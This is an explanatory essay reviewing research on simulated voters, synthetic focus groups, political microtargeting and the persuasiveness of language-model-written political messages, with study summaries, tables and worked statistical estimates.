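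Harvard's Ash Center has published a more specific case for simulated polling. Campaigns have searched social media for reactions to the news for a decade or more, and language models are trained on similar material. Unlike old posts, a model can answer questions that nobody has discussed, and a campaign can prompt it to explain its answers. The article also recommends generating more data about populations too small to measure reliably. This is the weakest part of the case, because simulations have tended to be least accurate about small groups, and simulating more members of a group adds no information about the real ones.

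*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published on Election Day, argues against synthetic focus groups. Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Within minutes the model lists the arguments that worked, the groups that may have shifted and the message to use next. Porter objects to the answer because "no voter actually gave it." A plausible answer may replace evidence without anyone noticing, while an absurd one would do little harm because the manager would ignore it.

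Porter adds that people with nearly identical profiles can react to the same message in completely different ways, and that simulation understates this disagreement. Politics also changes faster than the market for household goods, so what a model learned from old text goes out of date sooner. MiroFish's users try to solve this by supplying recent news, but when Verasight's researchers did so, most of their simulated answers got worse.

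Simulation can still be useful even though its predictions do not come from voters, provided that the campaign checks them. Porter accepts that simulation can sometimes match human data. Its value depends on what the campaign would otherwise have used to choose its message, which is often its own staff's judgement.

### How well professionals predict persuasion

Campaign staff are poor judges of which messages persuade, so a synthetic focus group need not be very accurate to outperform them. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 172 written messages that practitioners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and tightening border security. For example, a group that campaigns for legal cannabis told readers that 66% of Americans in a recent poll supported legalisation.

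Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a survey experiment that measured the effects of political messages. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or none, then asked everyone for their opinions on those issues. This produced 67,215 observations. Separately, 1,524 practitioners made 22,763 predictions of how well the messages would work, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

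Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated how persuasive the messages were, but once the researchers allowed for that, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved the predictions.

Some of the apparent failure may be noise, since the experiment had at most about 390 observations per message. But noise can't explain why professionals did no better than the public, because the researchers judged both against the same measurements.

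Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign workers, who are often younger, more political and more progressive than the swing voters they want to reach, mistake what persuades them for what persuades others. Stafford also notes, from an interview with Broockman, that the experts disagreed with one another about which messages would work. A campaign can make some use of that disagreement by averaging. If each forecaster's predictions correlate at *r* with the real effects, and any two forecasters' predictions correlate at *c* with each other, the average of *k* forecasters correlates with the real effects at

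$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

Suppose that *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.05. One person's forecast is nearly worthless, but the average of five people's forecasts reaches 0.20 and the average of twenty reaches 0.32. If *c* were 0.5 because everyone shared the same conventional wisdom, the average of twenty would reach only 0.14.

In the tests by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts, even in megastudies. Few campaigns have a large pool of forecasters, so one that relies on instinct could plausibly choose better messages with a model's help. It would do better still to follow Kalla's advice and test the messages on people.

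A synthetic focus group helps less with this choice because it produces a conversation rather than a predicted effect. A strategist then has to judge from the conversation which message would persuade, a task that practitioners did badly.

### What a focus group is for

Parties also use focus groups for purposes other than choosing messages. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a simulation can serve those purposes and proposes rules for parties.

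Proponents of synthetic focus groups start from the faults of human ones. A typical human group has six to ten people, who talk for an hour and a half to two hours. One or two forceful people can dominate, and others may hide unpopular views. Retirees, students and people without full-time work find it easiest to attend. Recruitment takes time, and a scandal can change the conversation so much that a party can't compare a new session with last month's.

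Even so, a focus group can show a party how people form their views together, which a survey can't. Members try out arguments, pick up each other's phrases and settle what counts as common sense. Novelli and colleagues call this meaning-making and argue that no current simulation can replace a human group for it, even when the risk is small. Language models tend to be agreeable, so simulated groups reach a consensus that real ones might not. Novelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents playing opposing political camps drifted back toward the model's usual norms. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, simulated participants gave stereotyped opinions, repeated themselves and soon ran out of new ideas. Such groups are of little use to a party looking for concerns it hasn't thought of.

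The other purpose is decision support, which helps the party choose among options it already has. The paper identifies three suitable uses for simulation here: narrowing down a long list of messages, exploring how reactions might change after an event such as an opponent's attack, and varying assumptions such as turnout to find out which ones matter. How far the party may rely on the results depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

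| Risk | Examples | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Rough ideas and shortlists | Invented personas may be enough |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Scheduling, allocating staff | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected with quick human feedback |
| High stakes | Paid advertising, targeting | Human feedback on the simulation, then human groups or experiments before anything goes out |

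Targeting is in the last row, so a party following these rules could not decide who gets which message by simulation alone.

Better data can reduce some of a simulation's risks but add others. A digital twin needs a great deal of information about the person it simulates, possibly including political opinions, which are especially sensitive. Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), prefers a middle course of synthetic populations that match the overall make-up of the electorate without copying individuals.

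The paper illustrates the rules with an imaginary party that is testing three messages for swing voters. In the simulation, message A does best but raises doubts about its credibility, B comes second and C gets little interest. The party then holds three human focus groups, which raise different doubts about A from those in the simulation and respond most strongly to B. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attack on it and finds that it is vulnerable on cost. It rewrites the message and tests it on another human group before buying advertisements.

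Two steps in this example look weak. The party drops C because of the simulation alone, so it never finds out if the simulation was wrong. The second weak step is the use of three groups of six to ten people, which contain at most 30 people in total. If swing voters were evenly divided between A and B, a random sample of 30 would still split 60–40 or more unevenly over a third of the time. People in a discussion also influence each other, so their answers tell the party even less. A focus group also has no control group, so it can't show how far a message changes opinion. The rules allow experiments instead of human groups before a message goes out, and an experiment is a much better way to choose between messages.

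Novelli and colleagues also expect factions within parties to misuse synthetic focus groups. Factions have long selectively leaked or quoted focus group findings, as in Britain's Labour Party, and they could rerun a cheap simulation until it gave the answer they wanted. The paper therefore recommends that parties record how they designed each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, let another team demand a rerun or a human focus group, and bring in outside auditors when the stakes are high.

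Novelli and colleagues' proposal would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's supporters to design attacks, fine-tuning messages meant to keep particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The first ban is far broader than the others because it would also cover attacks that accurately describe a rival's record. Novelli and colleagues concede that the bans would not be self-enforcing.

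### Parties that stop listening

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, raised a wider concern in the interview with Karpas. Politicians help decide what the public discusses. She fears that if they use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat its output to the public, political reality will have something artificial at its core. An opinion that the simulation wrongly attributed to voters could then influence the debate even if no voter held it.

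Novelli and colleagues worry about how synthetic focus groups will affect the parties that use them. A simulation takes hours and a set of human focus groups takes weeks, so strategists under pressure will choose the simulation. After several elections, their staff may no longer be able to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or notice when a silence matters. The party may also start using simulations to choose policies by predicted popularity, when it had meant only to test existing proposals.

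One objection is that people gave similar warnings about calculators and satellite navigation. The paper argues in response that interpreting a conversation takes sustained practice, and that a party can't recover the skill during an electoral crisis. Another objection is that parties won't dismiss their experienced researchers, but the paper argues that those researchers have no influence if nobody consults them. The argument draws on research into automation in other fields. Its claim about parties is still a forecast, and the paper includes no measurements of a party that has lost these skills.

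The paper acknowledges that cheap simulation may be a net gain for a party with no research staff to lose, because the alternative is no evidence at all. The findings on practitioners' predictions strengthen this argument, since such a party would otherwise be guessing. But the cheapest simulations use invented personas, and Novelli and colleagues expect only well-funded parties to afford the most detailed digital twins, so poorer parties may get a weaker version of the tool. A poorer party could also end up worse off if it trusts the simulation too much, for example by spending its whole budget on one message when it would otherwise have tried two.

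Research with real people is imperfect too. Stromer-Galley thinks focus groups have always been a kind of simulation of the public. Some campaigns now use AI to hear from more real people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what people care about. The people who reply may be unrepresentative of voters, but they can raise subjects the campaign had never considered. Some campaigns also use the chatbots to change voters' minds, so the same conversation can be both research and persuasion.

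### What voters think of it

Voters dislike AI most when it could deceive them, according to a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC's foundation (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*).

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable if undisclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
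| Imitation of the campaign's own candidate's voice | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure made little difference to these judgements, and it can have drawbacks. In another AAPC Foundation study, described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and voters became significantly more distrustful of the labelled videos.

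Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested reactions to campaign conversations with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they considered highly important. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking. Participants then rated six things:

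- how willing they were to take part
- how far the contact threatened their freedom to form their own opinions
- how acceptable it was
- whether it would have a positive impact
- whether they would avoid campaigns in future
- what they thought of the organisation behind it

In both countries, people judged the chatbot more harshly than the human on every measure except willingness to take part. They also judged the campaign more harshly when its purpose was openly persuasive, on the same five measures in the United States and on all six in the United Kingdom. A campaign could therefore change some people's minds with a chatbot and still lose the trust of others who hear that it uses one. However, the participants were reacting to a description that openly stated the purpose and the use of AI, not to a real conversation.

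Simulated voters are unlikely to provoke the same reaction, because the public never interacts with them. Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, told Greenwood that voters are more comfortable with back-office uses such as analysing data. If a person delivers the message, voters would not see that the campaign used a simulation to choose it. Voters' disapproval therefore gives campaigns a reason to keep chatbots away from the public, but little reason to stop simulating voters or to disclose that they do.

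## Matching advertisements to voters: the 2023 microtargeting trial

A campaign that simulates voters may hope to learn which message to send to which kind of person. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested how much that knowledge helps persuasion. Without using a language model, they measured how thousands of real people reacted to a range of advertisements and worked out which ad was most persuasive for each kind of person. They then tested on new people whether targeting persuaded more than sending everyone the best single message. Targeting clearly worked better on one issue, and using a single personal trait was enough to get the benefit.

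### Cambridge Analytica

Many people first heard of microtargeting through Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The company said it could match political ads to voters' personalities, and claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz that also collected information about the friends of people who took it. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

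The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available methods, and that its claim to hold 5,000 data points per person may have been an exaggeration. Neither regulator measured whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

The existing evidence points to small effects. Scientific American describes research on false news stories in the 2016 election, which estimated that the average adult saw one or a few of them and that they moved vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. That estimate relied mainly on people's memories of what they had seen. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a consistent but small benefit from matching ads to personality in four studies. It estimated that ads that fit people's personalities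 would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 than ads with a typical mismatch. It counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad as persuasive, which is easier to achieve than changing their opinion.

The public has continued to dislike the practice since the company closed. In 2020, over three quarters of Americans thought it unacceptable for social media companies to use data to run targeted political ads, according to researchers writing for the Cato Institute.

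### The trial and its results

Tappin and colleagues ran their trial in 2022 on Lucid, an online survey platform. The MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes its two phases. In the first, over 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. The ads either supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's proposed immigration reform, or opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the answers to predict which ad would work best for a person with given traits.

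In the second phase, they randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to one of four conditions:

| What people saw | Campaign strategy it represents |
|---|---|
| Basic information only | No advertising |
| An ad chosen at random | Advertising without testing |
| The ad that did best overall in phase one | Testing without targeting |
| The ad the model chose for that person | Testing and targeting |

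Comparing the last two rows isolates the value of targeting. Many claims about microtargeting instead compare targeted ads with random or badly matched ones, which also credits targeting with the benefit of dropping weak ads. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) has this limitation because it compared targeted ads with random ones. It used a similar two-stage design, with five ads against Joe Biden during the 2020 election. Targeting made a negligible difference among partisans. It did make a difference among voters who supported neither party, but a single strong ad might have worked just as well.

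In the 2023 trial, ads targeted by one trait were about 70% more effective than the best single message. Rand told MIT News that this was a substantial advantage but "clearly not mind control." The percentage compares two effects and doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. If the best single message raised support for a policy by 2 points, a 70% advantage would add another 1.4 points.

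The advantage also differed considerably between the issues. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in its summary of the trial that targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. The 70% figure is an average over both issues, so the advantage on basic income must have been well below 70%.

Targeting probably showed a clearer advantage on immigration because the most persuasive ad varied more between groups than it did on basic income. Immigration divides Americans by party, so an argument that persuades Democrats may not persuade Republicans. Basic income was less central to party politics, and the same objection, such as its cost, may have worked best on nearly everyone. The trial did not test this explanation, however, and chance may have contributed to the difference. If the 5,000 people were divided evenly between two issues and four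 conditions, each condition had about 625 people for each issue. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the difference between targeting and the best single ad would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so the trial could easily have missed an advantage of a point or two on basic income.

Tappin and colleagues ran a second study in which the campaign chose the issue each voter seemed most open to changing their mind on, instead of choosing among ads on one issue. Targeting did slightly worse than sending everyone the best tested ad, according to Gilbert + Tobin, though it did much better than a campaign with no testing. If most people are easiest to persuade on the same issue, targeting can add little.

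### Why one trait did as well as several

The researchers varied how many of each person's traits the model used, from one to four. Adding traits such as ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit. Gilbert + Tobin report that targeting worked best with just one trait.

Part of the reason is probably that traits overlap. Someone's ideology is easy to guess from their party, so adding ideology helps little. The rest is due to sample size. Every added trait divides the phase-one participants into smaller groups, and the ad that scores best in a small group has often done so by chance.

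Suppose 10,000 people each watch one of 20 ads, with 500 people per ad. The table shows what happens if all 20 ads actually work equally well within every group.

| Groups | People per group and ad | Standard error, in points | How much better than average the apparent winner looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | 250 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Two parties, two sexes, three age bands | 42 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The values in the last column are due entirely to chance. Each is 1.87 standard errors, which is how far the largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve typically exceeds the average. With 12 groups, a real advantage of 2 or 3 points would be hard to distinguish from false ones. A good statistical model reduces the problem by using information from similar groups, but it can't recover detail that the data don't contain.

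The finding makes microtargeting seem less sinister but also easier to do. A campaign doesn't need thousands of facts about each voter if targeting by party alone achieves most of the gain, and voters in many American states register with a party. In the experiments used to test GPT-4, real effects also differed by party more often than by any other trait.

### Presidential ads that worked alike on everyone

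Other research on real campaign ads has found less potential benefit from targeting. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 political ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad, for a total of 34,000 people and 59 experimental comparisons.

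On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on their vote was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues found no sign that these small averages concealed large effects on particular people, with some moving towards a candidate and others away, although this had been a common view among social scientists. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people in closely contested states and elsewhere. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones.

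These results rule out large effects on particular groups, but not differences that would matter to a campaign. In one analysis, ads moved Democrats' votes 0.6 points further than Republicans', with a standard error of 1.1. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 2.8 points, a range much wider than the average effect. The 0.6-point difference is also an average over all the ads. If one ad worked better on Democrats and another worked better on Republicans by the same amount, the average difference would be zero, but targeting would still make the ads more effective.

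Tappin has since studied this question with far more data. In a November 2024 talk, *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, he described an analysis of hundreds of experiments on ads that American campaigns had paid for. He and his coauthors estimated how the ads' effects differed between groups and simulated a campaign that targeted ads using those differences. They concluded that the gain from targeting was likely to be small in practice, "perhaps even negligible given current campaign practices."

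This is a better guide to elections than the immigration result. The 2023 trial asked about policies, and people can often learn something new about a policy from one video. Voters already know a great deal about presidential candidates, and party loyalty decides most of their votes. The trial's immigration figure is probably close to the most that targeting can achieve.

### What testing is worth without targeting

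Campaigns can gain a lot just by finding their best ad. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every qualifying test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive has 146 experiments, 617 video ads and over 500,000 respondents. It includes every result, so campaigns could not leave out unfavourable ones. Four of the paper's eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, though the others analysed the data independently.

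The table shows the effects on vote choice, in percentage points. The last column shows how much the ads' effects varied, excluding variation due to chance.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 |

These differences are large relative to the averages, though they look tiny. Ads are often 50% better or worse than the typical one. Stafford similarly argues that the gap between two ads is usually far bigger than the gap between personalised and generic versions of the same ad.

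How much a campaign gains from choosing depends on the number of ads, how much they differ and how well it can tell them apart. If true effects follow a bell curve, the expected effect of the chosen ad is

$$\mu + \rho\,\tau\,e_k$$

where μ is the average effect, τ the standard deviation between ads, and ρ the correlation between the test results and the true effects. The number $e_k$ is the expected value of the largest of *k* standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for five ads and 1.54 for ten.

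If a campaign has five ads and samples of the size typical in the archive, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for party and other traits, ρ would be 0.78 in the 2018 races and the chosen ad would be 57% better than average. In the 2020 presidential race, ρ would be only 0.34 even with larger samples, because the ads were so alike, and the chosen ad would be 16% better than average.

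Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that wins one net vote for every $200 of untested advertising. In the simulation, making an ad costs $15,000 and testing it costs $2.50 per respondent. The campaign does best when it spends 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing extra ads.

| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Votes gained with testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
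| $1 million | 5,000 | 6,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 40,197 | 61% |

A rich campaign can test more ads and then show the winner to more people, so testing increases the advantage of having money.

Research assistants coded the ads for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that scholars or consultants believe matter, but almost none of these consistently predicted which ads would succeed. For instance, "pushy" ads raised candidates' favourability more than other ads did in both sets of 2020 races, but were no better at winning votes. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, which supports Porter's warning that what a language model learned from old text soon goes out of date in politics.

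### What a survey leaves out

Participants in these experiments watch an ad once, usually to the end, and answer questions immediately. Outside the survey, voters skip ads, see the same one many times and hear opposing messages. Hewitt and colleagues expect effects in the field to be much smaller, and their simulation assumes that all ads lose the same share of their effect there. Nobody has tested that assumption. An ad that makes a strong first impression may be forgotten sooner than others, or become irritating after repeated viewings, so the ad that performs best in a survey might not be the best one to buy.

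Experiments during real elections are harder to run, and few are large enough to compare ads. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times and measured the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct. They found a small effect and cited earlier research in which such effects faded quickly.

Opinion surveys also don't measure turnout. A campaign may care less about changing minds than about getting its supporters to vote or keeping its opponent's supporters at home. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) concluded that targeted ads discouraging people from voting probably reduced turnout. It also cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups. Targeting may therefore be more useful for turnout than for persuasion. It may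 also be more useful for fundraising, since a campaign can learn from who donates after each message and spend the donations on more advertising.

Feedback on persuasion is much harder to get because a campaign can't see how anyone voted. Rand contrasts this with a company selling widgets on Facebook, which learns at once who bought one and can keep improving its targeting.

A campaign also has to find the people it wants to reach. Participants in the 2023 trial reported their own traits, but campaigns rely on voter records, purchased data and the categories that platforms offer. For example, a targeted ad might beat the best single message by one point among people the campaign has classified correctly and do one point worse than that message among the rest. The average gain would then be 0.6 points if the campaign classified 80% of people correctly, and zero if it classified 50% correctly.

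### Replacing the first phase with a language model

A campaign could replace the 23,000 people in phase one with a language model that simulates each group's reaction to each ad, then choose ads based on the results. Interviewing that many people would cost $57,500 at Swayable's price. Simulation wouldn't reduce the $300,000 cost of producing 20 ads unless the campaign used it to reject weak scripts before filming.

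A model doesn't need to be very accurate to help a campaign that does no testing. Suppose a campaign has ten ads, with an average effect of 2 points and a standard deviation between ads of 1 point. An ad chosen at random would yield 2 points on average, and the best ad would yield 3.54. By the formula above, choosing an ad with a model whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with the ads' true average effects would yield 2.77. Testing each ad on about 200 respondents would do just as well, at a total cost of roughly $5,000. The model would also have to reach that correlation among ads for the same cause, and GPT-4's correlations were lower in comparisons of that kind.

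In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg, an Oxford researcher who studies persuasion by AI, told the University of Oxford that even leading models could not always reproduce the opinions of narrowly defined groups, which seemed necessary for accurate microtargeting. Strictly speaking, the model has to predict differences in the effects of messages correctly.

To see how accurately the model must predict group differences, suppose the campaign has already measured the ten ads' average effects on real people and asks the model how two equally sized groups differ in their responses. In each group, an ad's true effect departs from its average with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is a generous assumption for targeting. If the campaign knew these departures perfectly, the yield would rise from 3.54 points to 4.18. The table shows the yield with imperfect predictions.

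| Correlation of predicted and true departures | Predictions shrunk by the right amount | Predictions as spread out as the truth | Predictions twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 3.09 | 2.69 |
| 0.41 | 3.66 | 3.53 | 3.25 |
| 0.7 | 3.88 | 3.85 | 3.65 |
| 1 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4.06 |

The second row uses GPT-4's correlation for differences between parties, adjusted for sampling error. At that level, targeting adds 0.12 points if the campaign shrinks the predictions correctly, but does harm if the model exaggerates group differences as much as GPT-4 exaggerated average effects. Getting half the possible gain requires a correlation of about 0.68. Deciding how much to shrink the predictions also requires experiments on people.

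Those experiments may make the model unnecessary. About 530 respondents per ad, divided equally between the two groups, would measure the departures well enough to reach a correlation of 0.68. Testing ten ads would take 5,300 people and cost about $13,000, and a campaign that has pretested its ads on that many people already has the measurements if it asked for their party. If the departures were only a quarter as large, the same accuracy would take about 84,000 people and $210,000. A model that could replace those respondents would be much cheaper, but with departures that small, even perfect targeting would add only 0.05 points.

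## Messages tailored by language models: when personal data helps

The 2023 microtargeting trial matched voters with finished advertisements. A language model can instead write a new message for each reader, using whatever a campaign knows about that person. The campaign doesn't have to produce many versions in advance or decide which group gets which. But the personal data will improve the messages only if the model can predict what persuades different kinds of people.

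Experiments have had mixed results on whether personal data helps. In studies that measured people's opinions and compared tailored messages with good general ones, personal data usually added little or nothing. Studies that matched messages to personality found a benefit, as did an experiment in which GPT-4 debated people. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes and compared tailored messages with different alternatives.

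### GPT-4 with correct, false and no data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 Americans while they took a survey. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion, party and ideology. The researchers then divided them at random:

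- 64% read a message that GPT-4 wrote using between one and nine correct facts about them.
- 10% read a message that GPT-4 wrote using false facts.
- 16% read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data.
- 10% read no message.

Each message was about 200 words and argued for a position on one of four issues. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the person, without revealing that it had any information about them. The table shows how much the messages changed support for the position, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

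| Issue | Correct data | False data | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Overall, messages written with correct data were 1.4 points less persuasive than messages written with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true effect of using the data could plausibly range from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.9. On China and NATO, the messages written without data were significantly more persuasive.

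In the NATO results, GPT-4's messages did better when it had no data about the reader than when it had correct data. Correct data beat false data by 4.7 points, which on its own would look like strong evidence for targeting.

More data didn't help either. Each additional fact raised the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and no single trait worked significantly better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored messages than younger people. That was the only significant difference among the six traits tested, and six tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such difference by luck.

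Hackenburg and Margetts use the term "best message" for the one written without personal data, but GPT-4 wrote a new one for each participant and nobody pretested them. A campaign that tested several general messages and kept the strongest could expect it to do better than the average of these untested messages, so the comparison, if anything, overstates the advantage of targeting.

They suggest three possible explanations. The most persuasive arguments may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may get a group's most common view right but treat every member as typical, and so write something stereotyped and off-putting. Simulated respondents show the second and third problems. A message written for a stereotype of a retired Republican could easily put off real retired Republicans more than an untargeted message would.

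### The same arguments in different words

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- a general message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
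- a six-turn conversation in which it made direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The control group read or chatted about board games.

In most conditions, opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the general message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they are evidence against a large benefit from tailoring but can't rule out a small one.

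Argyle and colleagues also compared GPT-4's tailored messages with its general ones. The wording differed, but summaries of their core arguments overlapped strongly. This overlap helped the researchers test tailoring separately from the quality of the argument, as they wanted to do. It may also explain why tailoring achieved so little, since two phrasings of one argument will probably persuade mostly the same people.

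Party affiliation seems to be the trait most likely to change which message works. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested messages matched to the reader's party on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 wrote about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations using the language and beliefs of that party. Compared with plain GPT-4 messages, the matched messages were 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for a statement and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too weak to matter. The plain messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than messages by professional political consultants.

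### What makes a conversation persuasive

Personal data might be more useful in a conversation, where the model can keep adjusting its argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested this in more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models, on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people reported their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after.

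The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the prompt. They trained models on earlier conversations, along with each person's opinion, reasons, and nine demographic and political facts. They also trained a second model on the same information to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

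Other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
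| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

With a basic prompt, the models moved opinion by 8.34 points, and personal data increased that effect by about 5%. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, so the gain from personal data was about the same as that associated with one or two more claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

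These results are compatible with those of Argyle and colleagues. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment needs about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces that number, but Argyle and colleagues had only about 320 people reading each kind of message. The apparent conflict over conversations may have the same cause. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. For effects of 2.5 to 4 points, that advantage is only 1.0 to 1.6 points, close to the smallest difference Argyle and colleagues' experiments could detect.

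*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that telling a model to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. For GPT-4.1, the instruction cut the effect on the share of people persuaded from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The models were still more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Conversations with the models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

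### Matching a message to a personality

The case for personal data rests mainly on psychological traits. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky studied openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things and examine oneself rather than prefer the familiar. British participants completed a questionnaire measuring this trait and rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model scored how far each ad's text would appeal to open people. The researchers defined the mismatch between person *i* and ad *j* as

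$$m_{ij} = \lvert z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j) \rvert$$

where *z* expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the average. They then estimated how much a person's rating fell with each unit of mismatch, allowing for differences between people and between ads.

| Ads | Participants | Fall in rating per unit of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | 0.07 |
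| Real Facebook ads, repeated | 804 | 0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | 0.03 |

For the last two rows, the models rewrote real ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. ChatGPT's rewrites produced a matching effect, but it was less than half as large as the one among ordinary ads. A newer model might produce a larger effect.

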